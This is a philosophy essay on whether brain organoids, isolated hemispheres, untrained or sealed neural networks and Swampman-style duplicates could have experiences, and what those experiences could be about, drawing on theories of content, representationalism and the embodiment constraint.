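# What a mind never connected to a world could experience

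## The question and the cases it covers

A brain organoid is a small three-dimensional tissue, grown from stem cells, that reproduces some features of the developing brain. Its neurons connect to one another and fire, and in some organoids the electrical activity resembles that of a preterm infant's brain. In *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, Tangermann (2026) reported that an international team had kept some organoids for five years to study how they age. A typical organoid has no eyes, ears or skin, and no body whose hunger or injury could affect it. Every signal its neurons receive comes from other neurons in the same tissue.

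Many researchers doubt that a brain organoid has any experiences. If one does, it is hard to say what those experiences could be of. People's experiences are usually of something, such as a red mug, a square tile or a pain in the left foot. An organoid has no foot and has never been in contact with a mug or a tile. The same puzzle arises for an artificial neural network, a program built from many simple units with adjustable connections, if it has never received outside data.

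### Islands of awareness

In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) introduced the term "island of awareness" for a conscious system whose experiences are not shaped by sensory input and cannot be expressed in behaviour. Sensory input includes signals from the body, so a brain that could still feel its own heartbeat would not qualify. By "conscious" they mean that the system has subjective experience, which they confirmed when Cecconi, Laureys and Annen asked them in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*.

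Bayne and colleagues discuss three candidates: whole brains that researchers keep alive outside the skull, organoids, and brain hemispheres that surgeons have disconnected to stop severe epilepsy. The brains and hemispheres once belonged to an animal or person who saw and heard things, but organoids never did. An extracted brain raises the question whether consciousness needs ongoing exchange with an environment, and an organoid raises the further question whether it needs a history of such exchange. They leave this second question open and see considerations on both sides. If consciousness needs contact with an environment to develop, the lack of any past contact counts against the organoid being conscious. But an organoid grows as an intact whole, without the damage that a severed hemisphere or an extracted brain has suffered.

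A never-connected system has never had sensory contact with an environment. The term describes the system's past and leaves open whether it is conscious. An island of awareness is conscious by definition, and may have seen and heard for decades before it was isolated. In CIFAR's *finding islands in the uncharted waters of consciousness* (2020), Seth argues that islands of awareness would challenge theories that treat the body or the environment as a necessary part of consciousness itself. A conscious hemisphere that was cut off last year would be enough to challenge those theories, but not the view that a mind needs to have had contact with a world at some point.

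Bayne and colleagues also make a point about knowledge. Nobody can ask a clump of cells in a dish what it feels, but the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni thinks researchers can test whether it has a mind, as Weiler (2026) reported in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*. One candidate test is the perturbational complexity index. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, record the electrical response, and calculate how complex it is. In people, high values go with consciousness, including during dreams. But the index is a single number, which can't distinguish an experience of colour from one of pain. So researchers might establish that a disconnected brain has experiences without establishing what they are like.

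Researchers have decoded parts of people's dreams from brain activity, and Bayne and colleagues mention that decoding might in principle recover the content here too. But they doubt that the correspondences between activity and content in ordinary brains would hold in atypical ones. Cecconi and colleagues raise a related worry about measures of consciousness, using the example that a body temperature of 40°C indicates illness in a woman but good health in a bird. The problem seems harder for decoding content, because a decoder needs a full set of pairings between brain patterns and experiences, which researchers compile from the reports of people who can speak.

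### Character, content and two kinds of history

Phenomenal character is what an experience is like for the one who has it, such as the sourness of a lemon for the person biting into it. Content is what a state represents or is about. Someone to whom a mug looks red and to the left of a keyboard is in a state that represents the mug as having that color and position. The state can be mistaken, for instance if the mug is white but lit by a red lamp. Character and content occur together in ordinary life, but it may be possible for one to vary without the other. Representationalists deny that character can vary independently, because they hold that the content of an experience fixes its character.

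A system's own history is its past causal contact with an environment. For example, a woman recognises her brother's footsteps on the stairs because she has heard them for years. A system's inherited history is the process that shaped its plan before it existed. A new smoke alarm has never been near smoke, but its designers built it to respond to smoke. Similarly, human eyes form in the dark of the womb, but natural selection shaped them to respond to light.

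This second kind of history makes the organoid a difficult case. An organoid has no past of its own, but its cells carry a human genome that evolved through a long line of ancestors who saw, heard and felt pain. If inherited history can give a state its content, an organoid's states might have content.

### Why dreams do not settle the matter

A sleeping brain is largely cut off from its surroundings, yet it produces dreams full of faces, rooms and falls. People under the anaesthetic ketamine can have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences while input from the body and the world is blocked. These cases show only that experiences can have specific content without a working connection to the world at the time.

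Even if experience doesn't require a present connection to a world, it may require a past one. Croxford and Bayne (2024) point out in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* that every brain known to generate experiences from within has had a long history of embodiment and contact with an environment. Such brains therefore provide little evidence about what a brain without that history can do.

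Evidence about dreams supports the point. Elce, Bontempi and colleagues (2026), in *Individual traits and experiences predict the content of dreams*, collected 1,687 dream reports from 207 adults in Italy, who recorded each morning what had been going through their minds before they woke. The researchers compared these with 351 reports from another 80 people during the lockdown of spring 2020. The lockdown dreams were more emotionally intense and contained more references to limitations, and both effects faded over the following years. So recent experience affects what people dream, but the study can't show how much of a dream depends on experience. A dream of a locked front door presumably needs a dreamer who has come across doors, but the brain might be able to supply the dream's colours and spatial layout without having learned them.

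Brains that permanently lose their connections were also once connected to a world. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons cut the links between a diseased hemisphere and the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied 26 people who had this operation at ages from under one year to 49. In the eight isolated hemispheres they could analyse, they still found the coordinated activity that normally accompanies daydreaming and reflection, although they stress that such activity doesn't establish consciousness. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded from ten children and found slow waves like those of deep sleep, which they provisionally interpret as a sign of absent or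 reduced awareness.

Theodor Rüber, one of the researchers on the first of these studies, guesses in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* that if an isolated hemisphere has any experience, it is perhaps like dreaming. The guess is reasonable for a hemisphere that spent years or decades attached to a person, but an organoid has no comparable history on which to base a guess. Colombo and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that some arguments against conscious organoids don't apply to the severed hemisphere because it developed in contact with a body and a world.

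### The cases

Present connection, own history and inherited history can vary separately, and the cases below combine them in different ways.

| Case | Present connection | Own history | Inherited history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dreaming adult | Largely blocked, but reversible | Long | Natural selection |
| A brain cut off in adulthood | None | Long | Natural selection |
| A fetus | Limited: its own body and the womb | Short and growing | Natural selection |
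| An organoid | None, in the typical case | None | Natural selection, through the genome |
| An accidental duplicate of a person | Normal, from its first moment | None at its first moment | None |
| A network trained on data and then sealed | None | Indirect, through the data | Designers |
| A network trained on noise | None | Input, but none that carries information about a world | Designers |
| An untrained network | None | None | Designers |

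Several entries in the table need qualifying. Croxford and Bayne stress that the fetal brain develops in response to signals from growing organs and from the womb, so the fetus is not a never-connected system, even before it can see. Some organoids can also receive outside signals. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* (2025) describes organoids that survived for over nine months and formed cells resembling the eye's light receptors, which responded to light. Laboratories can also fuse brain organoids with retinal ones. The table's organoid row covers only organoids without any such channel.

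The organoid has less inherited history than the table suggests. A genome is a plan for a brain inside a body, and many of the body's signals are missing from the dish. Croxford and Bayne report that in organoids grown without outside guidance, cell types appear in random places and proportions, and the same kind of region may form twice while others may be missing. It's not obvious how much of the plan a tissue has to carry out before the plan's history counts in its favour.

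The accidental duplicate is an imagined exact copy of a living adult, formed when particles come together by pure chance. Its brain has all the structure of a normal adult's, including memory traces, but the duplicate has no personal or evolutionary history. In that sense it is the organoid's opposite. If the duplicate would see red on looking at a tomato in its first moment, then neither kind of history is necessary for experiences of red.

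Training gives a network its own history, if anything does. During training, a procedure adjusts the strengths of the network's connections in response to examples. The patterns in photographs of dogs come from actual dogs, so a network trained on such photographs has an indirect causal link to dogs, even if engineers later seal it off from all input. Whether this link counts as contact with an environment is disputable. A network trained on random numbers goes through the same procedure, but the patterns it picks up don't come from any object. In an untrained network, the connections still have their random starting strengths. Designers have shaped only the layout, though even the layout may reflect what they expected the network to process.

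Comparing rows helps show which factors matter in a given theory. The dreamer and the severed adult brain differ mainly in present connection, so a theory that treats them differently must give weight to that connection, or at least to the possibility of restoring it. The severed brain and an exact, equally sealed duplicate don't differ internally, so a theory that distinguishes them must give weight to history.

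### Four possible answers

One view is that a system never connected to a world has no experience. Croxford and Bayne defend this for organoids without sensory input or motor output, while *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (2025) calls such dismissals premature. Content can be a reason to deny experience. Suppose that relations to an environment fix what a state represents, and that an organoid has no relations of the right kind. Then its states represent nothing, and if every experience has to represent something, it has no experiences. The question of what its experience is about would then have no answer, because there would be no experience.

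Another possibility is experience without content. The organoid would be conscious, but its experience would not be of a colour, a shape, a pain or anything else. The nearest human parallel is the "white dream", in which people wake with a sense of having dreamed but can describe nothing of the dream. *A dream EEG and mentation database* (2025) classifies such reports separately from reports of no experience. In three studies that Colombo and colleagues cite, researchers woke sleepers repeatedly through the night, and between 33% and 50% of reports were of vague dreams without content.

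A white dream might be a dream with ordinary content that the sleeper has forgotten, or a minimal experience that never had any content. *Dreaming Characteristics in Non-Rapid Eye Movement Parasomnia* (2024) sets out both readings. *The individual determinants of morning dream recall* (2025) favours forgetting, because long, light sleep was associated with both white dreams and remembered dreams, and because people more vulnerable to interference failed to recall the content more often. But *Nondual Awareness and Minimal Phenomenal Experience* (2020) treats experience with little or no content as a real phenomenon. It recounts an early psychoanalytic description of "blank dreams", in which only an empty screen appears, though the screen is arguably a kind of content.

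The two readings show how absent content differs from unknown content. As *Reporting dream experience* (2013) notes, a person can report having had a detailed experience without being able to report the details. If that is what happened, a better memory would have supplied them, whereas a dream with no content would leave nothing more to remember. White dreams can't decide the case of the organoid, since the people who have them also have a past. At most they show that contentless experience is possible in a brain like ours.

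The organoid's experience might, on the other hand, have specific content. It might be an experience as of a red patch, for example, even though nothing red has ever affected the tissue. This answer fits most easily with our not knowing what the content is, since the content would be definite whether or not anybody ever found out. But the answer is a claim about the organoid and needs its own defence, because our inability to tell what an experience is about doesn't show that it is about something in particular.

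Finally, the content might be indeterminate. Suppose activity passes repeatedly from one end of a line of cells to the other. In an animal's brain, this activity might represent something moving left, something moving right, or a tone rising in pitch, depending on the line's connections to the eyes or ears. An organoid has no such connections. If the remaining facts about the tissue fit all three readings equally well, no reading is the correct one. Even an observer who knew every physical fact about the organoid, past and present, could not name the content, yet that observer would not be missing any fact. Better measurements could in principle help only if the content were merely unknown.

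Indeterminacy seems easier to accept for content than for phenomenal character. Marks on paper can be ambiguous between two messages, but it is strange to suppose there is no fact about whether an experience is like hearing a tone or like seeing something move. Representationalists hold that content fixes character, so if the content is indeterminate, they must accept that the character is too. Someone who finds that impossible can deny that content fixes character, or can look for something inside the tissue that makes one interpretation correct.

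## Theories that tie content to causal history

Nothing red has ever affected an organoid, so it may seem obvious that an organoid could not have an experience as of a red patch. Whether this is right depends on what makes an experience an experience of anything. Many philosophers think that a state represents what it does because of how the system relates to things outside it. Some of them also think that what a state represents settles what it is like to be in that state. Together, these views yield an argument about never-connected systems:

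1. The content of an experience fixes its phenomenal character.
2. Relations to things outside a system fix the content of its experiences.
3. A never-connected system does not have those relations.
4. Therefore, a never-connected system has no experience with a specific character.

The argument's first step is representationalism, and its second is a strong form of content externalism, the view that what a state represents depends partly on relations to things outside the system. Speaks (2009), in *Conflicts between internalism about phenomenal character, externalism about content, and intentionalism*, distinguishes a weak form of externalism from a strong one. On the weak form, a person and an exact duplicate could differ in some of the contents of their experiences. On the strong form, any content could be present in one and missing in the other. The argument needs the strong form because,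 if outside relations fixed only which particular mug someone sees, a system never connected to a world might still represent a colour or a shape.

Speaks points out that steps 1 and 2 are inconsistent with phenomenal internalism, the view that exact internal duplicates have experiences of the same character, whatever their surroundings or past. Anyone who accepts both steps must therefore accept phenomenal externalism, the view that what an experience is like depends partly on the subject's relations to things outside it.

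Step 1 also has a weaker and a stronger version, which Peters (2014) distinguishes in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*. On the weaker version, experiences can't differ in character without differing in content. An organoid without content could then be conscious, but its experience would have the same character at every moment, whatever its neurons were doing. On the stronger version, character is identical to content of a certain kind, so a system without content has no experience. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, two of the best-known representationalists, hold the stronger version. Tye later wrote that the character of an experience of red is just the colour red, "out there in the world". Speaks (2015), in *Is Phenomenal Character Out There in the World?*, argues that this is the same view in different words, because a subject still has to represent red for there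 to be anything it is like for that subject. So the question for an organoid is still whether any of its states represents red.

All three steps are disputed. Ned Block and Murat Aydede reject step 1 because they think character and content can vary independently. Philosophers who think a system's internal structure gives its experiences their content reject step 2. Step 3 is false if natural selection can supply the relations for an organism that has never encountered anything, or if, as Jerry Fodor's theory holds, it is enough that outside things would affect the system in the right way. Most of these theories date from the 1980s and 1990s, before researchers grew brain organoids, so applying them to organoids and untrained networks involves some extrapolation.

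### Which outside relation gives a state its content

The simplest externalist theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose snakes cause a state in an animal, and garden hoses sometimes do too. On the simple theory, the state represents snakes-or-hoses, so the animal makes no mistake when it reacts to a hose. Peters explains that this is a serious problem, because a state that can never be inaccurate doesn't seem to represent anything. A better theory has to explain why the state is about snakes in particular.

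Dretske's explanation appeals to function. According to McIntyre, in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, Dretske starts from a property that plainly physical things can have and tries to build up to mental representation from there. The needle of a car's fuel gauge, for example, moves with the fuel level, and its makers gave it that function, which is why a stuck needle misrepresents the level. Dretske thinks minds work on the same principle. Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, summarizes his thesis as the claim that everything mental consists in representing something, and that representing something always consists in having the function of carrying information about it.

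On this account, an experience of blue has its character because it belongs to a type of brain state whose function is to carry the information that something blue is there. Aydede (2025), in *What Constitutes Phenomenal Character?*, notes that a person's own colour vision played no part in the natural selection that produced it. People inherit the system from ancestors in whom its states did carry information about colours. Nothing blue has to be present now, so a hallucination of blue can have the same character as seeing blue. Aydede also quotes a suggestion by Alex Byrne and David Hilbert that colour vision evolved as a package, rather than each state being selected separately. If so, people might be able to represent a shade that never mattered to their ancestors.

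If that is right, step 3 is less secure than it looks. Someone who had never seen anything blue would still have states with the function of indicating blue. If an organoid grew the same type of circuit, that circuit's states could also have this function, despite the organoid's lack of a past. But tissue whose regions form in random places may not contain such a circuit.

Dretske also allowed that an individual can acquire functions by learning, for example when conditioning strengthens a connection because of what it indicates. The organoid hasn't acquired functions this way. Its connections may change as its neurons fire, but nothing outside it has ever rewarded or corrected those changes. Peters also doubts that learning supplies the most basic contents, since people learn that a red, round thing is a tomato but don't learn to see it as red and round.

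On Dretske's account, an untrained network seems less able than an organoid to represent anything. Designers can give an artefact its functions, but before training they haven't given any unit the function of indicating anything. Training could change this, because it keeps connections that help the network respond correctly to its examples. A network that engineers trained on photographs and then sealed could therefore have states that represent dogs. If they had trained it on random numbers instead, its states could indicate only patterns in those numbers.

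Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander also hold that a state's content depends on what past selection favoured it for. In the version Peters describes, a state represents snakes if it spread because it made animals act suitably when snakes were around. It doesn't represent hoses, even if they trigger it just as reliably, because reacting to hoses brought no benefit.

A thing can have a function of this kind without ever performing it. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, gives the example of a man having a heart attack. His heart still has the function of pumping blood, however badly it pumps, because selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. Similarly, cortical tissue in a dish might have functions it has never performed. Lalor reports that Millikan and Neander think evolution must supply certain primitive contents, such as the representation of edges, before learning can build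 on them. An organoid might have only these primitive contents.

Millikan takes a stricter view of thought in *On Swampkinds*. She argues that a thought refers to something only if the thinker has the right individual history as well as the right ancestry. A man can think about his wife partly because she has affected him. A brain raised in a vat is one of her examples of something that lacks the right individual history. So on her view an organoid could not think about any particular person or thing, though this doesn't settle whether it could have an experience as of an edge.

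Another view is that evolution designs the brain but gives it no content. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* defends Millikan's general approach using SINBAD, a theory that treats the cerebral cortex as a model-builder. The paper compares the cortex to a machine that makes a mould of any object put into it and produces a small plastic copy. If someone puts in a hat, the copy represents that hat, because the hat was its template and the machine's function is to copy shapes. A blob produced by accident represents nothing, even if it looks like Elvis. The paper applies this to early visual areas as well as areas that respond to whole objects, so even a cell that represents red must have been shaped by something in the world. An organoid might inherit the model-building machinery, but it has had no input to serve as a template.

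These theories disagree about the organoid, though they agree about most adult humans, who have both an evolutionary and an individual history. If natural selection alone can give a sensory state its content, the organoid's states might have content. If a state must also have been shaped by learning or something else in the individual's own past, the organoid's states have none. The choice between the theories depends partly on how much of early vision develops without visual input.

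Tye and Fodor rely instead on what would happen under certain conditions. On Tye's view, a state represents whatever it would vary with in optimal circumstances. For an evolved creature, circumstances are optimal when its senses are working as designed in the kind of place they were designed for. An organoid's optimal circumstances would presumably include a body and eyes, but it is hard to say what its states would vary with then. The same cell might respond to light if a surgeon connected the tissue to an optic nerve, and to sound if it were connected to an auditory nerve. Tye also requires that the state be ready to affect beliefs or desires, which an organoid may not have.

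Fodor's theory ties what a state represents to how one causal link depends on another. Suppose again that both snakes and hoses set off a state. If hoses do so only because snakes do, then breaking the link with snakes would also break the link with hoses, but breaking the link with hoses would leave the link with snakes intact. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence, and in his theory it makes the state represent snakes. As Speaks defines it, the dependence holds between laws, so the theory doesn't require the animal to have ever met a snake.

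An organoid gains little from this freedom. It has no eyes, so no law links red surfaces to its activity. Laws do link its activity to temperature, salts and electric current, so if the theory gives its states any content, that content would seem to concern the tissue's own chemistry. An untrained image network, unlike the organoid, has an input layer, and its connections determine how each unit would respond to any picture. But a unit with random connections would respond to a jumble of unrelated patterns. It is unlikely that its responses to all the others depend on its response to one of them, so the network probably lacks the asymmetry that would select one pattern as the content.

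Millikan raises a more general difficulty for theories that do without history. They must say which possible circumstances count, such as whether to consider how a thinker would respond with glasses or an electron microscope, at a magicians' convention, or on a testing ground for mechanical rabbits. She thinks the only way to decide is to look at the thinker's past or ancestry. The difficulty seems worse for an organoid than for a person, because a person has sense organs, which rule out many of the possibilities.

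### Swampman

The best-known accidental duplicate, which has neither kind of history, comes from a 1987 story by Donald Davidson. Davidson is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, the Swampman, moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson thought the replica can't recognise his friends, because it never knew them. He also didn't see how it could mean anything by the sounds it makes, or have any thoughts.

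Millikan had told a similar story in 1984, in which molecules come together by cosmic accident to form the reader's double. On her view, the double has no beliefs, hopes or fears. She later explained that Davidson was mainly concerned with the replica's lack of a personal past, whereas she was concerned with its lack of ancestors. The organoid has no personal past, but it has at least some of the ancestry that mattered to Millikan.

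Both of them accepted that the double has no thoughts. Other philosophers, whom Lalor calls "Swampman intuitionists", found this so implausible that they rejected any theory that implies it. They argued that Swampman surely has thoughts, because he answers questions, weighs up plans and finds his way home.

The original passages are about thought and meaning, and don't address what it is like to see a colour or feel a pain. Representationalism extends the problem to experience. If causal history fixes content and content fixes phenomenal character, then Swampman feels nothing when he stubs his toe, although he shouts and limps just as Davidson would. The lecture handout *inverted earth* (2009) states that it seems quite plausible that Swampman's experiences have phenomenal character, but that they can't if representationalism and an evolutionary theory of content are both true.

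Dretske accepted this result and denied that Swampman has conscious states. To make this denial easier to believe, he imagined a whirlwind that happens to assemble an exact copy of his Toyota. The needle on the copy's fuel gauge moves as the tank empties, but no one gave it the function of indicating fuel, so Dretske thought it doesn't represent the fuel level.

The example is fairly persuasive about representation, but I doubt that it applies to feeling, because nobody thought the original gauge felt anything. Someone could agree with Dretske that none of Swampman's states represents anything and still be confident that his toe hurts, which would mean rejecting step 1 of the argument. Even *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, which denies that Swampman's states have real content, leaves open that he has purely phenomenal states.

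Tye at first tried to avoid Dretske's conclusion. In a passage from 1998 that Peters quotes, he proposed that normal conditions can vary with the kind of creature. If a creature has a design, they are the conditions it was designed for. Otherwise, they are the conditions it happens to live in, provided that it functions well there for long enough. Swampman does well on Earth, where his inner states lead him to treat objects appropriately, so those states can come to represent the things they track. According to Peters, Tye later sided with Dretske.

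Peters objects to Tye's proposal with the case of a creature whose new inner state makes it flee from a harmless, slithery animal. Fleeing wastes energy, so the state doesn't help the creature function well, and on Tye's proposal it has no content. If the slithery animals then catch a disease that is deadly to the creature, fleeing becomes useful. The state gains content and, if it meets Tye's other conditions, becomes conscious, even though the creature's brain and behaviour have not changed. It is hard to believe that infecting or curing other animals could change whether the state is conscious.

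Even if Tye could answer this, his proposal would be of little help for a system with no environment. When a creature has no design, the proposal relies instead on a place where the creature lives and functions well. An exact copy of a brain that forms in a sealed container has no such place. An organoid can live for years in a dish, but it has no behaviour that could be appropriate or inappropriate to the objects around it. At most, its states might track the temperature or the nutrients in the fluid, which are very different from what we experience when we see a red patch or feel a pain in the foot.

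Very brief contact with the world may be enough to give Swampman's states content. In Lalor's example, Swampman appears just as the man he copies is about to shoo away a fly. A moment later, both begin to move a hand. If there is a fly near Swampman too, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving, and Lalor thinks his states are about the fly from then on. But if something moved Swampman to a different planet at every instant, each with its own species of fly-like insect, he would never complete an act of perception. Lalor thinks he would then have no contentful states at all, because nothing would tie him to one environment rather than another.

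This is about the weakest condition a history-based theory can set, and a never-connected system still fails to meet it. An organoid with working light receptors might be a borderline case, because a flash of light would be actual contact with a world. But Swampman also arrives with a full set of human abilities, such as following a moving insect, and contact then connects those abilities to a world. It isn't clear that an organoid has any abilities that a flash of light could connect.

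### Do imaginary creatures matter?

Many defenders of evolutionary theories think they can ignore Swampman. Peters describes David Papineau's comparison with chemistry, in which our ability to imagine some other substance filling the lakes is no objection to the claim that water is H2O. Papineau thinks Swampmen are equally irrelevant to a theory of representation as long as they remain imaginary, but he admits that actual cases would be a real threat.

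Millikan's version of this reply depends on her account of "real kinds". A real kind is a group whose members resemble one another for a reason, so that we can learn about some of them by studying others. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs copy their genes from a common stock and face similar pressures. Davidson and Swampman also form a real kind, since they have exactly the same inner constitution, but it doesn't follow that Swampman belongs to a real kind with the rest of us. If humans have a salivation reflex, we can infer that Davidson has one, and from this that Swampman does too. Millikan considers this inference sound, but it works only because Swampman happens to match one particular human. Nothing connects him to humans in general, so human psychology doesn't cover him. And because he has no ancestors, his brain has no function, and she says that thinking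 is no more its function than making good soup would be.

This reasoning does not apply to organoids. An organoid's cells are copied from human cells, a connection that Swampman lacks. Researchers can learn about human brain development from organoids, and this is no accident, so an organoid may well share a real kind with human brain tissue. But Millikan adds that each kind supports inferences only about certain properties. Studying one bullfrog can teach us about the anatomy of other bullfrogs, but not how many spots they have. We don't know whether we can infer that an organoid has content from its kind, as we can infer a bullfrog's anatomy, or whether content is more like the number of spots.

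In *What really lives in the swamp?* (2025), Andrew Richmond tries to revive the Swampman argument without claiming that Swampman belongs to any particular kind. He imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which one they have. Both teams study how their subject navigates, remembers and tells things apart, and they explain these abilities by describing what his brain states represent. It seems both would succeed equally well. Richmond concludes that such explanations don't rely on selection history, just as scientists conclude that a task doesn't rely on a brain area if an animal without that area performs it equally well and in the same way.

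I find this a better argument than the bare intuition, but it concerns explanation in cognitive science rather than experience, and even if it succeeds, it gives little support to the claim that an organoid's states represent anything. The scientists have plenty of behaviour to explain in Swampman's case, but an organoid doesn't navigate or recognise anything, so researchers would have less reason to describe its states as representations.

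Peters takes up Papineau's challenge and looks for actual cases. Every kind of representation must have first appeared in some creature. Suppose a random mutation gave a creature a new inner state, which responded to something in its surroundings and made it act in a way that helped it survive. Its offspring inherited the state and behaved in the same way. On the evolutionary theory, the state has content in the offspring, because it now has a short history of selection, but not in the parent. The parent is therefore a kind of real-life Swampman, and there have been many like it.

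According to Peters, the argument holds even if evolution is gradual and there was no sharp beginning, because it needs only a tiny difference between the last state without content and the first state with it. He also mentions Graham Macdonald's worry that if the parent's state represented nothing, then representing something can't be what helped the parent survive, so it is unclear how selection for representation ever began.

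The consequences are worse if content is also what makes a state conscious. The first creature with the relevant state would feel nothing, while its offspring would be conscious and behave identically. Consciousness would then seem to make no difference to behaviour. A defender of Dretske could reply that history often matters without changing what a thing does, since a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery buy the same groceries. But this reply is uncomfortable when applied to pain, because most of us think that the hurt makes us pull a hand away from a hot plate.

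Organoids and artificial networks are also real, so defenders of history-based theories can't dismiss them as fictions and need to address them. An organoid is a less direct counterexample than Peters's first creature, though, because we have no independent reason to think it represents anything.

### Experiences that seem the same

A different objection to phenomenal externalism is that two experiences should not differ in character if the person who has them can't tell them apart. Block's best-known example is Inverted Earth, a planet where everything has the complementary colour to its colour on Earth. The sky is yellow and ripe tomatoes are green. A traveller arrives wearing lenses that reverse colours, so everything looks normal to her. At first, her experience of a tomato misrepresents it as red. But if content depends on what usually causes a state in one's present environment, then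 after enough years the same state will come to represent green. Representationalism implies that the character of her experience must change too. Yet the traveller notices no change, and her experience seems to have stayed the same.

Evolutionary theories have an easy answer to this. Moving to another planet doesn't change what a state evolved to indicate, so the traveller's experience continues to misrepresent tomatoes as red and keeps its character. But *inverted earth* reports that Block then imagines Swampman making the same trip. Swampman's states have no evolved functions, and on Tye's earlier proposal their content depends on his present surroundings, so it should change once he has settled in.

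Externalists can reply that the traveller's memory is unreliable. If outside relations fix the content of experiences, they probably also fix the content of memories and words. When she says years later that tomatoes look just as they did at home, she is using a memory and a word whose content has shifted along with her experience, so her failure to notice a change doesn't prove that there was none. Tye and William Lycan have both defended this reply. But it implies that she could be completely wrong about whether her experience today is like the one she had as a child, however carefully she compared them. It also doesn't explain how the change takes place. If it is sudden, it is strange that she misses it, and if it is gradual, her experience must presumably pass through intermediate stages.

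Speaks offers a case that doesn't involve long-term memory. He imagines someone in whom the brain states that underlie Speaks's own experiences of red and of green both indicate orange. If this person switched rapidly between the two states, his experience would flash between red and green, while he represented the wall in front of him as orange the whole time. Speaks thinks this is impossible, and that theories based on indication, asymmetric dependence or natural selection must be wrong about perception because they allow it. But the case depends on phenomenal internalism. An externalist would deny that the experience flashes, because both states have the same content. Speaks finds internalism obviously true but admits that it isn't easy to see how to argue for it.

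Aydede's argument starts from actual differences in how people see colour. When people with normal colour vision pick out the purest blue from 40 evenly spaced samples, their choices spread over about seven neighbouring samples. So a sample that looks purely blue to Sam may look slightly purplish to Kim. A representationalist can say that Kim's visual system slightly misrepresents the sample's colour. Aydede then introduces Eve, whose brain processes colour just as Kim's does, but whose ancestors evolved separately, so her visual system works exactly as selection shaped it. Eve and Sam both represent the sample correctly, so representationalism implies that their experiences are alike. But since Eve's brain is like Kim's, she would surely say that the sample looks slightly purplish.

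A representationalist could insist that Eve's experience is like Sam's anyway, but that leaves unexplained why she describes and sorts colours as Kim does. The representationalist could also deny that there could be two such lineages. Aydede thinks biology may rule them out, but the representationalist needs them to be impossible in principle, and nothing seems to make them so. Byrne and Hilbert have suggested that a surface can have several colours at once, so that Sam and Eve each see a colour that the sample really has. On this view, some objects would be both pure blue and pure green, and ordinary people with good eyesight would fail to see many of the colours in front of them. Aydede finds this intolerable. It is certainly a serious drawback, though some representationalists may prefer accepting it to giving up their theory.

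The objection from indistinguishability has less force for never-connected systems than for travellers. The traveller has both experiences and can at least try to compare them, but nobody has been both an adult with a normal past and an organoid. If a patch of tissue in a dish had exactly the same structure and activity as a patch of someone's visual cortex, an externalist could say that they differ in character, and no subject could report otherwise. The general case for thinking that character follows what happens in the brain still counts against the externalist, and Eve provides some support for it.

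Aydede's own view combines elements of both sides. He calls it representationalist in a weaker sense, meaning that experiences represent but their content does not fix their character. A sensory system may need the function of indicating colours to produce any colour experience, but which experience goes with which state depends at least partly on the system's internal structure. If an organoid contained enough of such a system, its genome might supply the general function, and its wiring could make its experience one of blue rather than purple, even if nothing blue had ever been near it.

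## Theories that require a body or a use for internal states

People who disagree about what gives a state its content may still agree that an organoid has no experiences. Croxford and Bayne argue for this conclusion without choosing a theory of consciousness. They cite a review of 22 neurobiological theories, none of which has general support. The usual tests don't help much either. For example, doctors can ask a patient with a brain injury to imagine something and then look for the matching brain activity, but an organoid can't follow instructions.

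So they look for conditions that most theories already accept, and propose two. The embodiment constraint is that only a brain with a history of bodily and sensorimotor interaction has a real chance of supporting consciousness. Sensorimotor interaction means moving and sensing together, as when someone turns a mug to see its handle. The representational constraint is that only systems that represent things are candidates for consciousness. They think organoids without sensory input or motor output fail both conditions, and that this gives strong reasons to doubt that such organoids are conscious, though it doesn't rule it out.

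### A past in a body

Anyone who thinks that experience partly consists in contact with the world will probably accept the embodiment constraint. The more surprising claim is that many internalists should accept it too. Internalists think that only what happens inside the head makes a state conscious. One example is the identity theory, on which conscious states are brain states, so that pain might be a certain pattern of activity in the cortex. An organoid has neural activity, so it may seem that an identity theorist should consider it a good candidate for consciousness.

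Croxford and Bayne reply that much brain activity isn't conscious. Neurons are active during epileptic seizures, dreamless sleep and deep sedation. The identity theorist therefore needs a reason to think that an organoid could have the right kind of activity. The only brains known to have it belong to animals that have moved and sensed things.

They compare consciousness to reading. Everyone who can read has spent a long time with words, though it is conceivable that someone who had never come across writing could read, and perhaps no law of nature excludes it. They expect consciousness to be similar, because of how brains develop. Genes lay down an initial set of connections, and activity from the body and senses then strengthens some and removes others. They think the organisation that consciousness needs is extremely unlikely to appear without this activity.

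Their reply about dreams, that every brain known to dream also has such a past, applies to brain stimulation too. Activity in the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that responds to faces, may be enough to give a person an experience of a face when none is there. But the patch is then working as part of a whole brain, and there is no evidence that it would produce any experience if someone cut it out and stimulated it in a dish. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't show that a past is necessary, because the patch in the dish would still have its past while lacking the rest of the brain.

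It also matters whether a past is necessary in itself or is only the usual way a brain gets the right structure. Long and Resnik (2025), in *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, suggest that past sensory input may matter because it shapes the brain's networks. But if that is the reason, a brain that got the same structure in some other way should not need a past.

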